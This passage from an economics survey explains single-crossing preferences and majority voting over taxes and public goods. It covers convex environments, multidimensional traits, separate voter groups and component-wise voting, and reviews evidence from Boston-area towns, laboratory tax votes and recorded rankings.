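Bierbrauer and Boyer instead let politicians propose any affordable policy that gives people no reason to misrepresent their type, and offer favours to some voters but not others. For example, suppose a policy charges each of 60 rich voters $1,500 and pays each of 90 poor voters $1,000. A rival politician proposes to end this redistribution, charge everyone $700 and give $2,100 to a randomly chosen third of each group. All 60 rich voters prefer the rival's plan because they lose at most $700. The 30 poor voters who receive a favour also prefer it because they gain $1,400 after the charge, instead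 of $1,000, so the plan wins by 90 votes to 60.

Removing an income tax that discourages work would make the rival's plan even more attractive. Bierbrauer and Boyer prove that some policy that maximises total surplus and allocates favours at random can defeat any policy that maximises a weighted average of voters' welfare. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both politicians maximise total surplus, so they set marginal tax rates to zero. Actual income taxes differ, and Bierbrauer and Boyer treat the result as a benchmark. Marginal rates can be positive if voters are also loyal to parties.

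### Single crossing without an order on the options

The failure with three services suggests stating the condition without ranking the options by size. In *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022) require only that the utility difference between any two options a and a′, u(a, θ) − u(a′, θ), changes sign at most once as the type θ rises. The change can be in either direction, unlike in Milgrom and Shannon's definition. The condition is close to Rothstein's and ensures that the types who choose any given option form an interval.

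Kartik and colleagues then ask which utility functions satisfy the condition when the set of options is rich. They call an environment convex if, for any two options and any weights, some third option gives every type the weighted average of the two utilities. Lotteries have this property, and so do many choices among bundles of goods. In a convex environment, the condition holds if and only if utility has the form

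u(a, θ) = v₁(a)f₁(θ) + v₂(a)f₂(θ) + h(θ),

where f₁ and f₂ each change sign at most once and satisfy a property called ratio ordering. If f₂ is always positive, ratio ordering essentially means that f₁/f₂ always moves in the same direction as the type rises. People can care about any number of things, but these must combine into two summary scores, and higher types must put relatively more weight on one of them.

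The formula yΓ + Ω from the model with three taxes passes this test, with Γ and Ω as the two scores, f₁ = y, f₂ = 1 and h = 0. The ratio f₁/f₂ is then income, which rises from one household to the next. The form is sufficient even if the environment is not convex, so the two scores can depend on any number of taxes. The utility θ√g − t also passes, with √g and −t as the scores.

Driver, Gardener and Reader have utilities of the right form but fail the ratio ordering. The three services add up to three units, so the amounts of roads and parks can serve as the two scores. Then f₁ is a household's weight on roads minus its weight on libraries, and f₂ is its weight on parks minus its weight on libraries. This gives (0.5, 0.2) for Driver, (−0.2, 0.3) for Gardener and (−0.3, −0.5) for Reader. Ratio ordering requires the arrows from (0, 0) to these three points to fit within a half-circle, but the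 points surround (0, 0).

Cycles disappear if the households differ only in how they trade off roads against libraries. With weights of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the middle household's weights are the average of the other two households' weights, and both the middle household and the majority rank the plans c, a, b. Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that, if there is a lowest and a highest type, the condition holds in a convex environment only if every type's utility can be written as a weighted average of those two types' utilities, with the weight on the highest type rising along the order.

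The condition is harder to satisfy when the options include lotteries. Suppose Low values each of two patrols at $100, Middle values the first at $300 and the second at $150, and High values them at $350 and $340. Higher types value each patrol more, so the condition holds when outcomes are certain. Now suppose the town can either buy one patrol or apply for a grant that pays for two patrols half the time and none otherwise, with a tax that is $30 lower. Including the tax saving, applying is worth an average of $130 to Low, $255 to Middle and $375 to High, while the single patrol is worth $100, $300 and $350. Low and High therefore vote to apply and defeat Middle, who prefers the single patrol.

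If utility has the form that Kartik and colleagues derive, this cannot happen, and the majority ranks lotteries as the median type does. This result matters for elections in which voters are unsure what a candidate will do. But many common utility functions do not have this form. For example, if people dislike policies according to some power of the distance from their favourite, utility has this form only when the power is two.

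Preferences can also violate the single-crossing condition when households differ only in patience. Suppose a town can have five units of a service in ten years, or one unit now and six in twenty years. A household that values a unit ten years later at a fraction δ of a unit now prefers the first plan only if δ is between 1/3 and 1/2. Less patient and more patient households both prefer the second plan.

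### Several traits

When people differ in several traits, a type no longer has just two neighbours to be compared with. In *Convex Choice*, Kartik and Kleiner (2025) replace intervals with convex sets. Their condition requires that if two types choose the same option from a menu, so does every type on the straight line between them. Apart from details about indifference, this is the same idea as Grandmont's intermediate preferences. For any two undominated options, a flat boundary separates the types who prefer one from those who prefer the other.

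For example, a household might have utility θ₁q − θ₂t from a swimming pass with access q and fee t, where θ₁ measures how much it likes swimming and θ₂ how much it minds paying. For any two passes, a straight line in the plane of possible traits separates the households that prefer one from those that prefer the other, so the condition holds. To check that one household would not claim another's pass, it is then enough to check neighbouring types on the segment joining the two households' traits.

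Kartik and Kleiner prove that this shortcut works for every rule and every such line exactly when their condition holds and indifference is not too widespread. An example with one trait, age, shows how the shortcut can fail. Suppose people between 30 and 60 prefer evening passes and everyone else prefers morning passes. A town gives morning passes to people up to 30 and evening passes to everyone older. Nobody gains by misstating their age by a year, so the local incentive constraints hold, but a 70-year-old would gain by claiming to be 25.

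Over lotteries, the condition again leaves fewer possibilities. Under some regularity conditions, Kartik and Kleiner show that either people effectively differ in only one dimension, or their preferences have an affine form,

u(a, θ) = v(a) · θ + w(a),

in which each trait multiplies its own score and the results are added up.

For example, a household with traits (θ₁, θ₂) might value x parks and y libraries at √(θ₁x + θ₂y). The square root does not change how it ranks outcomes that are certain, so the condition holds for them. But suppose the choice is between a certain plan with 1.9 of each service and a coin toss between four parks and four libraries. Households with traits (1, 9) and (9, 1) each get about 4.36 from the certain plan and 4 from the coin toss. The household halfway between them, with traits (5, 5), also gets about 4.36 from the certain plan but about 4.47 from the coin toss,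 so it chooses the coin toss while the other two choose the certain plan.

With several traits, a condition that makes honest reporting easy to check may not make majority voting stable. Driver, Gardener and Reader have utilities of the affine form, with their three weights as the traits, so local incentive constraints would be enough to design a menu for them. Their votes still cycle, because their traits form a triangle and no household lies between the other two. With a single trait and strict single crossing, the same order of types makes honest reporting easy to check and majority voting stable.

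### Voters in separate groups

Sometimes people within each group differ in one trait, but people from different groups cannot be placed in a single order. Philippe De Donder considers this case in *Majority voting and the single-crossing property when voters belong to separate groups*. One of his examples is an income tax that pays for transfers of different sizes to different groups.

Suppose half the households have children and receive one and a half times the average transfer, while the rest receive half the average. In the earlier model where work has a quadratic cost, a household that earns a fraction q of the mean and gets γ times the average transfer wants a tax rate of (γ − q)/(2γ − q), if q is below γ. A family with children and 80% of mean earnings wants a rate of about 32%, while a childless household with 30% of mean earnings wants about 29%. Poorer households want higher taxes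 within each group, but not always across groups. The ratio q/γ still orders all households by the tax rate they want, but if the groups also differed in how strongly taxes discouraged them from working, generally no such ratio would exist.

De Donder proves that a Condorcet winner exists if single crossing holds within each group, favourites rise continuously with type, and every option is some type's favourite in each group. The winner is the median of all voters' favourites, with the groups pooled. In each group, one type likes this option best. That type and every higher type in the group prefer it to any lower option, and across the groups these voters make up half the electorate. The same argument, with lower types in place of higher ones, shows that it also survives against any higher option.

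The result relies heavily on the assumption that every option is somebody's favourite. As shown earlier, single-crossing preferences are then also single-peaked, so all the groups have single-peaked preferences on the same line and Black's argument applies to the whole electorate. This also explains why De Donder finds no majority cycles among the losing options, although the majority's ranking may not match any voter's. He shows that the assumption can be weakened, but the continuity of favourites is still crucial.

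### Deciding each service separately

A town that cannot order its households can vote on each service separately. In the example of spending on parks and libraries, the household with the favourite (2.2, 2) made every budget unstable. Taking the median of the five reported favourites for parks, and likewise for libraries, gives (2.2, 2). No household can gain by misreporting, because each wants the level of each service to be as close as possible to its favourite, whatever the level of the other. A majority would still prefer (2.1, 2.1), but the procedure gives a definite result because it doesn't put that alternative to a vote.

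The simplest case for such rules is separable preferences, where a household's ranking of the levels of one service does not depend on the levels of the others. Without separability, a household can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose a household wants either a pool or a gym but not both, and likes the pool alone best. If it expects the gym to win anyway, it should vote against the pool.

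Chatterji and Zeng (2023), in *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models*, ask how far one can relax separability and still decide each component on its own. Their example is a region that must choose railway stations for a sports complex and a shopping mall. Outside the city, people prefer stations closer to them along the line. Inside it, a metro connects all the stations, so people who live there may rank them in any order. A person's ranking of two city stations for the sports complex may also depend on where the mall goes.

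Chatterji and Zeng call preferences of this kind multidimensional hybrid. They consider rules that choose an option whenever it is everyone's favourite. If the set of possible preferences is hybrid and rich enough, every such rule that is strategy-proof splits into a strategy-proof rule for each component. Among rich sets, only hybrid ones allow strategy-proof rules to be split into component rules and built from them. To find a person's ranking for one component, the town holds the others at that person's favourite levels.

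All this assumes that every combination of levels is feasible, which a shared budget usually prevents. Suppose the three households that must divide three units among three services report (2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). The separate medians are (2, 1, 1), which costs four units. If they instead report the budgets that Driver, Gardener and Reader like best, each puts all three units into a different service, so the median for every service is zero and the town buys nothing. In *Strategy-proof voting for multiple public goods*, Alexander Reffgen and Lars-Gunnar Svensson study strategy-proof rules for cases where only some combinations are feasible.

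A tax and a single public good fail the requirement. Every household's favourite tax is zero and its favourite level of the public good is the highest on offer, so deciding the two separately would produce a pair that the town cannot afford. The town therefore has to vote on the tax and the public good together, which is why it needs to order households by how much extra tax they would accept for more of the public good.

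## Evidence from communities, laboratory votes and recorded rankings

Most studies address only indirectly whether real households fit into a single order. Economists who study where people live assume such an order and test its implications. Experimenters create the order by paying subjects according to a formula. Only recorded rankings can show directly whether an order exists, and the main study of this kind uses rankings of athletes, songs and cities, not of taxes and public goods.

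### Who lives in which town

Households choosing a town weigh the quality of its public goods, mainly its schools, against the price of its housing, which includes the property tax. The housing price therefore takes the place of the tax in a policy pair. If households differed only in income, single crossing would sort them into towns by income, as it did in the model of a city and two suburbs.

Real towns are more mixed than they would be if households sorted by income alone. In *Estimating Equilibrium Models of Local Jurisdictions*, Epple and Sieg (1998) carried out the first formal tests of such predictions, using a model in which households also differ in how much they value the public good. The model predicts sorting by income only among households with the same taste. If two such households live in different towns, the richer one lives in the town with better schools and more expensive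 housing.

People who differ in two traits usually have no single order, but the utility function in this model provides one. A household's ranking of the towns depends on its taste, α, and its income, y, only through the number

s = ln α + r(y^(1−ν) − 1)/(1 − ν),

where r and ν are positive constants that the researchers estimate. A higher s means a greater willingness to pay for better schools, so s is the household's type. A strong taste can make up for a low income.

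The census records incomes but not tastes, so Epple and Sieg assume that the logarithms of income and taste follow a joint normal distribution. For any trial values of the constants, they cut the line of types into one segment per town, each holding as many households as its town. The model then predicts the distribution of incomes within each town. They choose the values that bring these predictions closest to the census.

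In *Local Public Good Provision*, Calabrese, Epple and colleagues (2005) study the 92 cities and towns of the Boston area in 1980. They estimate a correlation of −0.02 between income and taste, indistinguishable from zero. By their estimates, a household with the median income of about $18,000 and a taste 0.4 standard deviations above average has the same type as a household with an income of $38,000 and an average taste. Income accounts for only about 13% of the variation in type, so the model predicts that towns' income ranges will overlap.

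Calabrese and colleagues judge that the model fits the towns' income distributions well. That fit is weak evidence for the single-crossing condition, because nobody observes taste. In the model, a poor family in an expensive town must care a lot about schools, even if it moved there for a job or inherited its house. Only the overall pattern of incomes, not any single household, can therefore count against the model.

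### Who decides a town's taxes

Since the residents of each town have a single order, the representative voter theorem applies, and the resident of median type should decide the school budget. The budget this resident prefers depends on what voters expect to happen after the vote. The simplest assumption is that voters are myopic, meaning they expect nobody to move and house prices before tax to stay the same. If spending rises by a dollar per household, a myopic family whose home is worth 1.5 times the average expects to pay $1.50.

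Epple, Romer and Sieg (2001), in *Interjurisdictional Sorting and Majority Rule*, tested whether public spending in the Boston area satisfied the conditions that majority rule implies, and rejected the models with myopic voters. Their estimates from where people lived were also hard to reconcile with their estimates from how towns voted.

Calabrese and colleagues looked for the reason by computing a full equilibrium for all 92 towns and comparing it with actual school spending, rents and tax rates. The Boston area is suitable because each town there is also a school district and relies mainly on the property tax. In 1980 the towns could also still set that tax freely. A year later, Massachusetts capped it at 2.5% of a property's value.

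The correlation between predicted and actual figures was 0.73 for spending and 0.94 for rents, but −0.67 for tax rates. Richer towns had lower tax rates than poorer ones, the opposite of what the model predicted.

Calabrese and colleagues then added peer effects, by letting the quality of a town's schools depend on its residents as well as its spending. In the new model, quality is

q = g × (m/M)^φ,

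where g is spending, m is the town's mean income and M is the mean income of the whole area. They estimate that φ is about 2.5, so a 10% higher mean income improves quality as much as 27% more spending does. With this change, the correlation for tax rates rose from −0.67 to 0.75.

The fit improves because families now pay extra for housing in rich towns to have rich neighbours. With peer effects, the model predicts that housing of the same standard costs 5.1 times as much in the most expensive town as in the cheapest, compared with 1.6 times without them. More expensive housing gives rich towns a larger tax base, so they can pay for their schools with a lower tax rate.

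Other explanations accounted for the original failure less well. State aid favoured poorer towns whatever tax rate they chose, which should have led them to lower their rates, making the model's error worse. Poorer towns might have set high rates to collect more from offices and factories, but the poorest already taxed such property more heavily than homes. Mean income could still be a proxy for something else that makes rich towns attractive, such as low crime. Even if the effect does come from neighbours, Calabrese and colleagues cannot tell whether classmates help children learn or families just like living near rich people.

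The model at first failed to fit tax rates, but later fitted them with the same single-crossing condition. Myopic voters take their neighbours as given, so peer effects do not change the order of residents. The original failure was therefore no evidence against the condition. The later success is only modest evidence for it, because the fit also depends on assumptions about voters' expectations, housing and the distribution of tastes.

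### Voting on a tax in the laboratory

Laboratory experimenters choose the payoffs, so they can make sure that voters have a single order. Agranov and Palfrey (2015), in *Equilibrium tax rates and income redistribution*, used this to test the Meltzer–Richard model, which predicts higher taxes where the median income is further below the mean. Evidence from real countries had been mixed. Agranov and Palfrey cite a study of 24 democracies in which Branko Milanovic found more redistribution where incomes were more unequal, but little sign that the median voter was responsible. Roberto Perotti studied 67 countries and found no significant link between inequality and the tax rates of the middle class.

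The payoffs follow the earlier example of that model. A subject with productivity w earns wx from x units of labour, at a cost of x²/2, and the n members of the group share the tax revenue equally. At a tax rate of t, a subject who cares only about their own payoff supplies

x = (1 − t(n − 1)/n) × w,

so a higher tax makes everyone work less. Let q be what a subject would earn without a tax, as a fraction of the group's mean. If q is below 1, the subject's favourite tax rate is

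t = n²(1 − q)/[(n − 1)(2n − (n + 1)q)],

and otherwise it is zero. The less productive are again the higher types.

For example, in a group of five workers with productivities of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 16, the favourite tax rates are 53%, 43%, 21%, 0% and 0%. The median worker's favourite, 21%, should win. If the top productivity rises from 16 to 24, the median worker is no more productive but has more to gain from sharing, and prefers a rate of 42%. At that rate, everyone would work about a third less than without a tax.

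Agranov and Palfrey compared groups with more and less unequal productivities under two voting procedures. In one, they asked directly for the median voter's preferred tax. In the other, two candidates who wanted only to win each proposed a tax, and the subjects voted for one of the candidates.

The average tax was almost exactly the rate that, in theory, the median worker would prefer. More unequal groups chose higher taxes, a large and statistically significant effect. Agranov and Palfrey found no significant difference between the two procedures, and little evidence that altruism or a dislike of inequality affected how people worked or voted. Judging by their votes, less productive subjects wanted higher taxes, as the theory predicts.

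So when people's payoffs have a single order, they vote much as the theory predicts, even though they must first work out how a tax will affect everyone's labour. The experiment cannot show whether real taxpayers' preferences have such an order, because Agranov and Palfrey built it into the payoffs.

The subjects also voted only on the tax. Their earnings then determined the revenue, which could equally have paid for a public good worth one unit of money per unit to everyone. Because the options lay on a line and the payoffs were single-peaked, Black's theorem predicts the same winner as single crossing. Telling the two explanations apart would require payoffs that keep the voters in order but dip in the middle, like those for the town's three packages after the cost overrun. Agranov and Palfrey (2020), in *The effects of income mobility and tax persistence on income redistribution*, again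 studied tax rates, but with incomes that can change and taxes that persist.

In experiments published in 1978, Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott had groups of five choose two numbers at once. Each subject had a favourite point in a plane and generally earned less the further the group's choice was from it. When there was a Condorcet winner, the groups' choices clustered near it. Even without one, the choices did not scatter across the whole plane, although the theory of unstable voting gave no reason to expect this. But these subjects wanted to move the group's choice in many different directions, unlike households choosing a tax and a public good.

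### Testing rankings for a single order

To show that a set of rankings is single-crossing, one has to find an order of the voters in which support switches at most once between any two options. With 30 voters there are far too many orders to try them all. But the further a voter is from the first voter in such an order, the more pairs of options the two rank differently. Once we know who is first, we can therefore order everyone else by counting these disagreements, and then check that the order meets the condition. Elkind and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds and checks the order in time roughly proportional to the number of voters times the number of options times the logarithm of the number of options.

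Robert Bredereck, Jiehua Chen and Gerhard Woeginger proved in 2013 that when no such line exists, the rankings contain at least one of two patterns. One is the pattern of Driver, Gardener and Reader, in which each voter disagrees with both of the others about some pair of options.

The other pattern involves four voters and two pairs of options. Suppose four households rank the options a, b, c and d as follows, from best to worst:

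| Household | Ranking | Prefers from a and b | Prefers from c and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a, b, c, d | a | c |
| Second | a, b, d, c | a | d |
| Third | b, a, c, d | b | c |
| Fourth | b, a, d, c | b | d |

If support switches only once between a and b, the first two households must be at one end of the line and the last two at the other. Each pair includes one household that prefers c to d and one that prefers d to c, so support for c over d switches at least twice along the line.

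These tests check whether any ordering of the voters gives single-crossing preferences. A researcher may instead want to test an ordering by a particular trait, such as income. In an example from *Single-crossing Implementation* (2019), a country chooses among flat tax rates of 25%, 28%, 33% and 45%. The researcher orders the voters by income and checks, for every pair of rates, whether the preference between them switches more than once. One voter out of place can break the property, so it is more useful to measure how far the rankings are from satisfying it.

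One measure of how far a set of voters is from single-crossing is the smallest number who must be removed to make the rest single-crossing. Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger show in *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015) that a computer can find this number efficiently. Voters with identical rankings can be placed next to each other in the ordering, so the algorithm looks for the chain of compatible rankings that includes the most voters.

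Another measure keeps all the voters and counts the swaps of neighbouring options needed in their rankings, but it is much harder to compute. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that is practical only when few swaps are enough. The algorithm finds one of the two forbidden patterns, which contain eight or nine comparisons, and tries reversing each comparison in turn. It repeats this while a forbidden pattern remains, so the work can grow up to ninefold with each extra swap. Faliszewski and colleagues measured how far elections are from several other restrictions, including single-peakedness, but not from single crossing.

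### How far recorded rankings are from single crossing

Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, tested 6,000 elections with 30 voters and 15 options each. They drew these from 12 collections of sports results, music charts and rankings of cities, countries and universities. A "voter" might be one week's ranking of tennis players, or an indicator, such as pollution, used to rank cities.

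Only 138 of the elections, or 2.3%, were single-crossing. These all came from weekly rankings of mixed martial arts fighters, which change little from week to week. They were single-crossing mainly because their voters disagreed so little, on average about only 6.5% of the pairs of options, or about 7 of the 105.

Most of the other elections were far from single-crossing. To make an election single-crossing, Boehmer and Schaar had to remove more than 17 of the 30 voters in about three-quarters of cases, and 20 or more in about half. Removing 28 always works, because any two rankings are single-crossing. When they removed options instead, removing six of the 15 was enough in only about 28% of elections, and removing ten in 56%.

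With 15 options, the test is very strict, because a single-crossing set can contain at most 106 of the 1.3 trillion possible rankings. Because the set is so small, the algorithm in *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* (2026) can compare a given ranking with every member to find the closest one. A survey that asked people to rank three tax packages would be a much easier test.

Rankings can also follow a clear order and still violate single crossing. Boehmer and Schaar arranged weekly tennis rankings by date and counted how often each pair of players changed places over a year. Single crossing allows at most one change per pair. Pairs averaged 1.31 changes, compared with 4.43 when the weeks were shuffled, so the date explains much of the pattern. But in a typical year, the pair that changed places most often did so about seven times.

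Small departures from the condition may not change the result of a town's vote. Suppose 971 of a town's 1,001 households have single-crossing preferences and the other 30 do not fit. The favourite package of the median type among the 971 still beats any rival it leads by more than 30 votes among those households, even if the other 30 all vote against it. This argument doesn't help when more than half the voters have to be removed for the rest to meet the condition, as in most of Boehmer and Schaar's elections.

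Most of these rankings do not express anyone's preferences, so they are weak evidence of how households would rank taxes and public services. Tests on human voters have mostly concerned other restrictions, and the results are no more encouraging. Boehmer and Schaar cite a study which found that more than 95% of voters in the 2002 Irish general election would have to be removed to make the rankings single-peaked. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues studied elections for president of the American Psychological Association and found no evidence that preferences satisfied restrictions of this kind.

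Yet in Boehmer and Schaar's data, 86% of the 6,000 elections had an option that beat every other by majority vote, even though all but 383 contained three voters who ranked some three options in the standard cyclic pattern. The share with a winner was lowest for the city rankings, at 37%, where the indicators often conflict because big cities tend to have both better healthcare and more pollution. Since winners are much more common than single-crossing preferences, a stable majority in a town is not evidence that its households have a single order.
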